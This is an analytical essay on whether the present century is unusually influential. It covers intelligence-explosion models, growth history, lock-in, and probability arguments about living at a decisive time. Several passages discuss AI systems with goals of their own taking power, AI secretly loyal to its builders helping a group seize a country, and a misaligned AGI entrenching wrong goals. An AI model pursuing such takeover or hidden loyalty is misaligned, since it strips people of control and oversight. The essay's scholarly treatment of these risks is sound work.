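Research gets harder whether progress fades or accelerates. Progress fades if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last, because the difficulty then grows faster than the workforce. It accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much. In the accelerating case, the doubling times never add up to more than eight months, however many doublings there are. Unlimited progress in eight months is impossible, so the assumption must fail at some point, but it could fail after AI has improved enormously.

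Economists express the condition through the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *R* is that total and *S* is the level of software, then *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*. With fixed chips and AI doing all the research, *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*. It follows that

time for the next doubling = 2^(1/*r* − 1) × time for the last one

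When *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. When *r* is 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the one before. When *r* is 3, each takes 37% less time than the one before, so if the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Software progress could still be fast even as it slows. With *r* at 0.7 and a first doubling in one month, software would become about thirty times better in ten months. Eth and Davidson think leading AI systems improve by roughly that much in a year from all sources, including better chips and higher spending. Halting the growth of computing power at that point would therefore not immediately pause AI progress.

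Estimates of *r* from past data vary widely. For image recognition, Epoch's median estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimate was 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson settle on roughly 1 to 4, then lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% probability that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year.

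### Objections to the speed-up

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch argue that these estimates rest on poor data and on a model that was never meant for such extreme conditions. They point out that researchers often measure effort by counting papers in one field, although ideas move between fields. Language models, for instance, use a technique that came largely from work on image recognition. Counting only the staff and computers of one AI company leaves out what the company learns from universities.

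Their most damaging point concerns computing power. They estimate that at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, computing power grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, staff at 0.85 and software efficiency at 1.1, all as continuous growth rates. They give computing power two-thirds of the weight in research and staff the rest. Dividing the growth in output by the weighted growth in inputs gives

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

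This value is almost exactly at the threshold, but it describes a period when the number of AI researchers and the supply of chips were both growing. If only the number of researchers grows, doubling it has a third of the effect, and the effective value falls to about 0.3. The same correction would turn Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 into 0.3 to 1.3, most of which is below the threshold. If research strictly requires more computing power, and more thinking can't replace it, no explosion occurs at any value of *r*.

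Eth and Davidson anticipate much of this. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also learn from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Another obstacle is that training a new model takes months, but developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for making the model better.

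The disagreement is therefore largely about whether methods that work in small experiments also work in the largest models. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much each discovers. They admit that this would not settle everything, because some tests need as much computing power as a leading model.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He considers the claim extraordinary enough to need strong evidence, and argues that its defenders have mostly assumed the growth they need to prove. He doubts such growth because good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and hardware runs into physical limits. He cites the finding that doubling the density of computer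 chips now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That example is weaker than it looks. Chip density doubled many times while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. Davidson estimates that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, so returns can be high even where ideas are getting much harder to find. But Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do. This is harder to answer, because the models of an explosion are mostly based on how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever those researchers are. Ho and Whitfill note that infinite copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose output barely made sense, would arguably have had little impact.

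One argument that this generation's work on AI is unusually important doesn't depend on an accelerating loop. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The number of AI workers that companies could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because each year running a model of given ability became ten times cheaper and the supply of chips for it grew two and a half times. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at a rate closer to AI's. They calculate that a 600-fold increase in research effort over ten years would produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. Their conservative scenario, which assumes no accelerating loop, has a ten-million-fold increase.

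MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow physical experiments and scarce equipment by raising the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a thousandfold margin. This allowance is a guess. If a field cannot advance without clinical trials that take years, a thousand times more thinking will not make up for the delay. They reply that the overall pace is an average, and that mathematics, computing and simulation could advance quickly while medicine or particle physics made little progress. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits that pattern.

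The main worry is that faster change would leave people too little time to make good decisions. If events had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI will transform the economy gradually, over decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and distinguishes inventing a method from building useful products with it and from getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. The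 number of AI papers has grown exponentially, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research automatically means more progress, because researchers tend to crowd around the same popular ideas.

An AI company that uses its own models can avoid most of the delays in adoption, and Clark's account suggests that this has happened with programming. The comparison with electricity is therefore a better reason to doubt rapid change in hospitals or government than in AI research. The comparison also makes it harder to see how a lead in AI research would turn into power over the rest of the world.

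### From better AI to decisive power

A small lead can become a large one if progress accelerates. Suppose two companies follow the path above with *r* at 3, one of them a month behind the other. About 73 days after the leader starts, it has completed five doublings, and its software is 32 times better than at the start. Its rival has not finished its second doubling, so its software is less than four times better. If both companies' software doubled steadily every month, the leader's would stay twice as good as its rival's. Because acceleration can widen a lead in this way, MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others.

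The example assumes that the rival cannot steal or copy the leader's work. It also measures software, not power. A country with much better AI would still have to turn it into weapons, factories or influence, and its opponents might have nuclear weapons and plenty of warning. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to overcome all of this a decisive strategic advantage. The growth models leave out the military and political factors that would determine whether 32 times better software would provide one.

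A small group might instead use AI to take over its own country. *Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post on routes to AI catastrophe, mentions AI systems secretly loyal to whoever built them, systems openly loyal to one leader, and stronger surveillance. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse to obey. If machines did those jobs, it would matter much less if people refused. This would work only after a government had handed much of its work to AI, so there may be time to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor put their hopes in limits on what people let AI do.

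AI systems with goals of their own might also take power from everyone. MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) points out that such systems would probably build a civilisation. Anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad for the very long-run future therefore has to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours. This is a judgment about how good the future will be, like preferring one country's dominance to another's.

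Present choices could last even if no single power came to dominate. Two rival powers could sign a treaty and build their military and police AI to obey it, provided that each could check the other's systems. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. How they were first divided, whether by auction, treaty or first arrival, could then shape the distribution of power for as long as civilisation lasts.

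### How AI could stop institutions from decaying

Institutions usually change because their founders die and their successors want something else. They also change when officials disobey or reinterpret the rules, when records disappear, and when rebels, foreign enemies or disasters bring governments down. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work people do, could remove nearly all of these causes. They conclude that a sufficiently powerful institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

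MacAskill illustrates their argument with a dominant world power that wants to make its constitution permanent. The government builds an AGI that understands the constitution and aims to enforce it. It then makes every military and police machine obey the constitution and prevent anyone from building machines that do not. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. When later AI systems have learned and changed, the government can reload the original to check whether they still have the right goals, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he meant.

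The copies protect against loss because digital information allows error correction. Suppose there are three copies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of having an error at a given place by the next check. If the machines always restore the majority version, an error survives only when at least two copies are wrong at the same place, which has a chance of about three in a million. With five copies, the chance is about one in 100 million. More copies or more frequent checks reduce it further. Human traditions lack this protection because each generation learns from the last and has no original mind to consult.

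Error correction by comparing copies works only if the copies fail independently. A mistake in the original AGI would be in every copy, so comparing them would never reveal it. The builders would therefore need to solve the alignment problem by giving the AGI exactly the goals they intended, which researchers cannot yet do reliably. An AGI with the wrong goals could preserve those just as faithfully, so a failure of alignment could also have lasting effects.

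AI could also make a regime last by changing its rulers and subjects. With advanced AI, Stalin might have copied his mind into a computer and staffed the Politburo and the army with the copies. Future rulers might live indefinitely, or design their successors and subjects to agree with them. MacAskill thinks such a dictatorship would hardly need surveillance, because its citizens would sincerely support it. People might also edit their own minds so that no argument could change their religion or politics. New inventions have unsettled many governments, but they would stop once nothing important was left to invent.

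Leaders could make their power permanent in stages. If they could hold power for ten years, they might use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because each period is twice as long as the last, 27 of them would cover more than a billion years. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each period would have about a 25% chance of surviving all 27, but if its chance per period were 80%, that would fall to about 0.2%.

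If the regime faced a constant risk of collapse of even one in 100,000 per century, it would almost certainly fail long before a billion years had passed. It can therefore be permanent only if it becomes steadily safer. Thorstad's argument about existential risk has the same structure.

In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky acknowledges that lock-in is a weak point in his case. He describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and says that no in-depth technical report backs it up. *AGI and Lock-in*, which came out later, partly fills this gap, but it mainly shows that someone with enough power and reliable AI could make institutions permanent, not that anyone would want to. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people would try, because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves and because people who care about their values want to protect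 those values from future enemies. But other rulers might decide to leave their successors free, and a dictator might change their mind.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from events other than extinction or an AI takeover. If he is right, about two-thirds of the variance will remain after this century, although it need not fall as much in any later century. A fall in variance doesn't by itself show that anyone has influence, because it could result from chance events that nobody was able to steer.

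He also thinks less is at stake in human extinction than the usual calculations imply. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he gives a better than even chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at around 50%. On those figures, the chance that the region would stay empty is only about a quarter. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than the usual figure. That reduction is small next to a number like 10¹⁴ lives, but it makes the quality of the future more important relative to survival.

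### Whether another revolution would follow

Even if AI transforms the world this century, a later transformation could matter more. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and neither of those was the last. AI might be the third of many such revolutions, including some that nobody has yet thought of. People living through a later one might have much better opportunities to shape the future, and could undo what earlier generations decided about AI. Most of the evidence that AI will be powerful does not help answer this objection.

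Believers can reply that AI could lead to lock-in, which would prevent any later revolution from changing the values in force. They can also reply that the later revolutions might arrive almost immediately. MacAskill assumes that AGI would bring many of the relevant technologies within years or decades, including indefinite lifespans and the settlement of space. In that case, this century would contain most of the important revolutions.

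The second answer depends on rapid progress. If limited computing power slows the research, or if adoption takes as long as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the later revolutions will be spread over centuries and other generations will handle them. Lock-in could still happen if progress is slow, since an AGI that enforces a constitution does not have to arrive suddenly, but nothing would then make this century the most likely time for it.

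People alive now might also leave the hardest decisions to wiser successors or to better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent AI could deal with some of the problems it brings, but say that other problems will arrive before it does, and that some solutions are feasible only in advance. For example, rival countries or companies might agree to share power while each still fears losing the race, but once one had clearly won, it would have little reason to agree.

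## The long record of economic growth

The world economy has grown far faster in the past two centuries than ever before, so the present looks abnormal even leaving AI aside. Economists measure this growth with gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, adjusted for price changes. According to *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), its growth rate first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BC, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.03% to 3% shortens the time the economy takes to double from about 2,300 years to about 23.

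The early figures are rough. Nearly everyone before 1800 lived barely above subsistence, so economists estimate ancient output mostly from estimates of population. For 10,000 BC, they multiply four million people by $400 each, which gives $1.6 billion. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) quotes the compilers of a standard set of population figures, who admit that they occasionally made numbers up. But if the figure for 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten, the average growth rate over the next 10,000 years would change by only about 0.02 percentage points, which is too little to affect the contrast with modern growth.

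### Why growth at this rate cannot last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky calculates what would happen if the economy kept growing at 2% a year, which is slower than the world economy grows now. It would double every 35 years, and in 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. MacAskill extends the calculation to 10,000 years and gets 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom. With Karnofsky's count of atoms, the figure is nearer 10¹⁶, which is still implausible.

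The obvious objection is that people can create more value without using more matter. MacAskill notes that the US economy grew by about half over twenty years without consuming more energy. In *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, Karnofsky replies with a deliberately extreme case. Suppose every atom in the galaxy were a person enjoying a perfect year, and every second of that year were worth as much as the world's current annual output. At 2% annual growth, the economy would reach even that level in about 9,000 years, and would then have to keep growing. Karnofsky doesn't claim to have proved this impossible, but he sees no good reason to expect a trend a couple of hundred years old to last for another 10,000.

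Growth could end in stagnation, or a catastrophe could cause a collapse from which the economy never recovers. Growth could also accelerate and reach its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could do so for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. In each case, Karnofsky expects this century to be one of the eighty or so fastest-growing centuries of all time.

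### Separate growth modes or steady acceleration

Whether growth is more likely to speed up or slow down depends partly on why it sped up before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits estimates of world output going back two million years to a model with a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the last. His preferred version has three of these periods, or modes.

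| Growth mode | Time for output to double | When it became the main source of output |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The economy grew about 250 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 140 times faster under industry than under farming. If another mode of growth brought a similar jump, the economy would double every one to two weeks. Hanson thought this could happen within a century, perhaps once computers could replace most human labour.

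Two jumps are very little evidence for a third. The model has also predicted recent growth poorly. If industry overtook farming in 2020, growth then should have been halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. MacAskill, writing that year, put the actual rate at around 3.5%. When Hanson tested the model on only the data from before 1900, it placed the change to industry forty years later than it did with all the data. He concluded that its dates were less reliable than its growth rates.

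Roodman instead looks for continuous acceleration, and he explains it by the way ideas spread. Only one farmer can use a plough at a time, but everyone can use the idea of a plough. Suppose an economy has one unit each of technology, labour, skills and equipment, and produces one unit of output. If people invest enough to double all four inputs, output quadruples, because there is twice as much labour, skill and equipment, and technology makes it all twice as productive. The economy can then invest four times as much, which triples its inputs and raises output ninefold, to 36, so each round of growth is larger than the last.

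A curve of this kind fits Roodman's figures from 10,000 BC to 2019 well, and it reaches infinite output in finite time. Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, and the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarises the projection as explosive growth by 2043 to 2065. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, since new ideas take time to spread and resources may run out. When he added natural resources to a related model, the simulated economy grew explosively, used them up and collapsed. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is unstable, and thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

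There are good reasons not to trust the date. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population growth rate has been falling since 1968. Hanson's best fit of such a curve to world output reached infinity in 2004. Roodman also tested his model by fitting it to the data up to a given year and simulating what came next. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The curve therefore underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates recent growth.

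Davidson explains why the acceleration might have stopped. For most of history, more ideas produced more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. This loop broke in the richest countries in about 1880, because people began to have fewer children as they became richer. Since then, income per person in the most technologically advanced countries has grown at a steady 2% or so a year. AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for more AI systems that could do research as well as people do. The past century and a half would then be an interruption, and the earlier acceleration would be a better guide to future growth.

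Davidson finds both stagnation and explosive growth, which he defines as more than 30% a year, plausible. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, he gives at least a 10% chance that AI will cause explosive growth this century, and at least a 25% chance that growth will slow until, by 2100, the world economy doubles only about every fifty years. The economists in the main survey he found all thought it 90% likely that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. But the survey showed them growth figures only for the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI, so it is weak evidence of whether they would reject his argument.

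### Recent economic models of AI

Economists who have studied AI and growth more recently disagree mainly about how much the tasks AI cannot do would limit overall growth. Those who expect AI to have a small effect start from the fact that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, aircraft and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises an article by Charles Jones, who points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because computing is only one part of most work.

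Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this idea of "weak links". Suppose that machines become infinitely productive at some tasks, which account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table shows how much output would rise.

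| Tasks automated without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive work, a third of the economy | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for *σ*, so even unlimited thinking at no cost would produce a single jump in output of only about a fifth. To study growth over time, they add a loop in which automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The results are preliminary, and the history behind them depends on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT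 which tasks firms had automated in each period.

Explosive growth could come much sooner. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several industries, where discoveries in one help the others and higher output pays for more research. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and automates 5% of tasks elsewhere, and growth becomes infinite within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough, but the speed of that spread is an assumption that cannot be derived from the historical growth record.

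*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) connects these models to the older loop between people and ideas. When AI becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more automated researchers, which has the same effect that population growth once had. But if some research tasks still need people, those tasks take up a growing share of research costs, and growth slows. Trammell and Korinek find that research may not be the most important thing to automate. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically without any automation of research.

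The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife edge". If AI replaces all labour, output depends on capital raised to some power *α*. Growth eventually fades if *α* is even slightly below 1, and output becomes infinite if *α* is above 1. This is a good reason to doubt that output would become infinite, but a weaker reason to doubt explosive growth. If *α* were 0.95, people invested a constant share of output, and capital did not wear out, capital would have to grow about a millionfold before its growth rate halved.

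Most economists still expect much slower growth. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists about a scenario for 2030 in which AI matches highly competent chief executives, and robots can do every task in automated factories. The median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in that scenario, about a ninth of Davidson's threshold for explosive growth.

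### What ordinary growth rates can show

American growth is far below Davidson's threshold, and the typical forecast is for only a small rise. Government agencies and private forecasters usually predict about 2% a year over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median forecast was 2.5% in each of five groups, including employees of AI companies.

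A sudden rise would also be hard to interpret at first. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as output straight away, whether or not the AI later makes anyone more productive. Output per hour worked would be a better test of whether it does.

Ordinary growth rates are evidence against a growth explosion having already begun, but they can't settle whether one will begin later. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that will eventually explode is indistinguishable for the next 75 years from one in which people must always do some of the work. A faster explosion should show up sooner. In their computer-industry case, several years of growth at 6% or more would be a much clearer sign than one good quarter.

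### A small civilisation on one planet

MacAskill also argues that the present is unusual, whatever the growth rate, because everyone lives on one planet. If humanity ever settles the stars, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilisation spread over many planets. For now, a single disaster could reach everyone. The population is also small compared with what an interstellar civilisation could have, so a given amount of money or effort is a larger share of the total. People can communicate with almost anyone else almost instantly, whereas a message to even the nearest star would take four years. An idea, a religion or a set of rules for AI could therefore reach all of humanity now, which might later be impossible.

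He considers this argument important but sets two limits on it. First, living on several planets would give little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which people who work on existential risk tend to rank among the most likely dangers. Second, the period of easy influence may be very long. Humanity could stay on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years, and then within the solar system for much longer. Light crosses the width of the asteroid belt in about an hour, so people living throughout it could still influence one another quite easily.

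### From an unusual era to an unusual generation

MacAskill considers growth the strongest argument that the present is unusually influential. If a few inventions will decide the future, people are more likely to make one of them when they are inventing things quickly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually high growth, and that this period lasts 10,000 years. If that chance is divided equally, each century in the period has a 0.1% chance. This is much higher than if the chance were spread equally over a billion years, but it is still small, and people in the year 5000 could make the same argument.

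If growth explodes this century, the whole period could end within a few decades, and people alive now would have a much larger share of it. But the reason to expect an explosion is that AI may be able to do research and production, which is the argument about mechanism again. Growth has risen a hundredfold before, which makes such an explosion less outlandish, but the record doesn't show that the next rise is due now.

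Fast growth may also be a reason to single out an earlier generation as unusually important. The essayist Freddie deBoer argues that growth has fallen sharply over the past fifty years or so. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, he says that the inventions of about 1830 to 1970, among them electrification, sanitation, germ theory and flight, did far more for human life than the iPhone. American income per person has stayed close to its 2% growth trend, so the fall is less dramatic than he suggests. But Karnofsky accepts that growth in the most developed economies is stagnating, and says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive before 2036. DeBoer's comparison is strong evidence about which inventions have improved people's lives most so far, but weaker evidence about influence over the distant future, because a technology can do little for living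 standards and still be able to destroy civilisation or lock in its values.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make its dangers arrive sooner. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it grows much faster, but an attacker has to break only one, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. The stakes could therefore be very high even if growth is modest.

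Rapid change could even reduce the influence of people who care about the distant future. MacAskill points out that long projects are easier to plan and fund in a stable world. Most people in such a world would neglect projects whose benefits take centuries to arrive, leaving the best ones to longtermists. Longtermists lose that advantage when technology changes quickly, because nobody can tell which institutions or problems will still exist in a hundred years. This uncertainty most affects plans that have to work for centuries. If AI will lock in some arrangement within decades, a plan to influence it only has to last until then.

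## Probability arguments: how unlikely is it that we live at a decisive time?

A person chosen at random from everyone who will ever live would almost certainly not be one of the most influential, however unusual their era. MacAskill bases his main argument against the hinge of history hypothesis on this observation. The dispute is mostly about what probability to start from before looking at any evidence about AI, and proposals range from one in a million trillion to about one in twenty.

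### The base-rate argument

The argument begins with the self-sampling assumption, the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class (the group of observers you count yourself among). If you knew only that you lived in Scotland, your chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there would be 100 in 5.4 million under this rule. In general, the prior probability of being among the top *m* people in a population of *n* is *m*/*n*.

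MacAskill then estimates the population. Like Bostrom, he gets 10¹⁶ people to come if humanity stays on Earth. If people also settle 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people at each, the total is 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential is then

10⁶ / 10²⁴ = 10⁻¹⁸

This prior is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of dealing three royal flushes in a row. If only 100 trillion people are still to come, it is one in 100 million.

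A tiny prior does not rule a claim out. Any particular order of a shuffled pack has a probability of about one in 10⁶⁸, yet someone who sees the cards laid out can be confident of their order. What matters is how strong the evidence is, which statisticians measure with the Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds. (A footnote in MacAskill's paper defines the factor as the posterior odds themselves, but his calculation works only with the standard definition.) A prior of one in 100 million means odds of about 1 to 100 million. Moving from there to a posterior of one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9, takes a Bayes factor of about 11 million (100 million divided by 9), which MacAskill rounds to ten million. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual standard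 of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive".

MacAskill had published an earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019. It gave a reason to doubt that anyone could have such strong evidence. The numerator of the Bayes factor can't exceed 1, so the factor can be large only if people at ordinary times hardly ever see evidence as convincing as ours. Suppose that in one of the past hundred centuries people had equally good grounds for thinking their time decisive, and were wrong. The chance of a false alarm is then about 1%, and the Bayes factor is at most 100. Starting from the post's prior of one in 100,000 for this century, a factor of 100 would raise the probability to only one in 1,000. MacAskill's own final estimate was between 0.1% and 1%, which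 he called "very made-up and very unstable". He also called the hypothesis "fishy", because he thought its appeal was better explained by a mistake in our reasoning than by its being true.

The 1% figure depends on how broadly one describes the evidence. People in many centuries have had the impression that their own time was momentous, and the history of false alarms limits how much that impression can raise the probability. The same limit doesn't apply to more specific evidence that nobody had before this century, such as machines beginning to do scientific research. But this evidence raises the probability only to the extent that it is more likely to appear at a decisive time than at some other time when people build capable machines.

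### What a short future changes

MacAskill's tiny prior applies to a civilisation that is certain to be enormous. Mogensen works out what happens if its size is unknown. Let *N* be the number of people now alive or still to come, in millions. If you knew that *N* was *n*, your prior probability of being among the million most influential of them would be 1/*n*. Since you don't know, you have to average over the possibilities:

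P = Σ (1/*n*) × P(*N* = *n*) = E(1/*N*)

Here E means the expected value. It is tempting to work out the expected population first and divide one by it, but 1/E(*N*) can be a very different number. William Kiely pointed this out in the comments on MacAskill's forum post, with an example about centuries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this century is humanity's last and a 90% chance that humanity lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected number of centuries is about 900, and one divided by 900 is 0.11%. But the correct prior that this century is the most influential of those remaining is

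0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000 = 10.09%

MacAskill replied, "I think I messed up this bit."

In Mogensen's own example, there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people then alive are the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about one in 77,000, to the prior, which is thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion. The figure is small only because it concerns an individual, and just one in 7,700 people alive could belong to the top million. For the generation as a whole, the prior is at least 10%, since the last generation is automatically the most influential of those that remain.

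This correction does little to support the claim that we are exceptionally influential members of a vast civilisation. Nearly all the added probability comes from futures in which the present generation ranks first because nobody comes after it. If a trillion trillion people follow, the prior is still one in a million trillion. MacAskill told Kiely that the large futures are the ones that matter to a longtermist, because being the most influential person in a small population is much less important. Kiely answered that people with a short future may have had the power to make it a long one. A generation that died out through an avoidable mistake would have had enormous influence and used it badly. This is close to what Parfit feared, but it applies only if the extinction was avoidable, and we can't determine that by counting possible people.

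Counting people who lived in the past doesn't help MacAskill's argument much either. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior probability of being among the million most influential people of all time is at most one in 100,000. Mogensen replies that nobody can send money to the past, so the comparison is irrelevant to whether to spend or invest. He adds that MacAskill believes the present is more influential than any earlier time, which is just the kind of claim the self-sampling assumption makes improbable.

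For the practical question, the evidence required depends heavily on whether we count people or centuries. The weaker claim covers only the next thousand years. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior of being in the top million is one in 100,000, and raising it to one in ten takes a Bayes factor of about 11,000. But a donor choosing between spending now and endowing a foundation is comparing times, and the prior that this century is the most influential of the next ten is already one in ten before any evidence.

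### Knowing that we are early

The self-sampling assumption treats people as if they had no idea where in history they were, but if humanity has a vast future, everyone alive today is among its first members. Out of a trillion trillion people, the chance of being among the first 100 billion or so is about one in ten trillion. Anyone who believes in a vast future already has to accept that coincidence, and given that people today are so early, it is much less surprising that they would also be influential.

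Suppose there is a 10% chance that the million most influential people all belong to the first 114 billion, roughly everyone born so far. Someone who knows they are in that group then has about a one-in-a-million chance of being among the most influential million, nearly a trillion times MacAskill's prior. About 7% of the group is alive now, so the chance that any given one of the million is alive today is around 0.7%. These results depend heavily on the assumed 10%, but that figure is modest, given some obvious reasons to expect the most influential people to come early. A small population on one planet is easier to wipe out than one spread among the stars, and whoever comes first can affect everyone who follows.

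MacAskill's advice to invest is open to the same objection as the belief he criticises. He calculates that money earning 5% a year above inflation would grow 17,000-fold in 200 years. A commenter on his post observed that this would make the first people able to invest for the long term more important than almost everyone who comes later. If the prior is strong enough to rule out a decisive time for spending, it should also rule out such an important time for investing.

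Karnofsky, in *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, argues that every view of the future makes the present look strange. He imagines someone who agrees that people will eventually settle the galaxy but expects it to take 500 years, or even 100,000, rather than happen soon after advanced AI arrives. On a timeline of the galaxy's history, that view differs from his by less than a pixel. Karnofsky thinks there is a more than 50% chance that people will never settle the galaxy, whether because of extinction, the limits of technology, interference by aliens or some other reason. But he says that being nearly certain of this would also require wild confidence about what will stop them.

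This is a good answer to people who reject the hypothesis merely because it makes our era special. It gives much less reason to think our century in particular is special, because a period of 100,000 years contains 1,000 centuries. Karnofsky concedes that the slower view lacks "the same urgency for our generation".

Another response to the coincidence of being early is the doomsday argument, which doubts that the future is vast. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) sets out the astrophysicist Richard Gott's version, in which the prior probability of a total population *N* is proportional to 1/*N*, and your place in the order of births is equally likely to be any number from 1 to *N*. Under these assumptions, *N* is, with 95% confidence, no more than twenty times your own place. If about 114 billion people have been born so far, there will probably be fewer than 2.3 trillion in all, and a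 total of a trillion trillion is practically ruled out.

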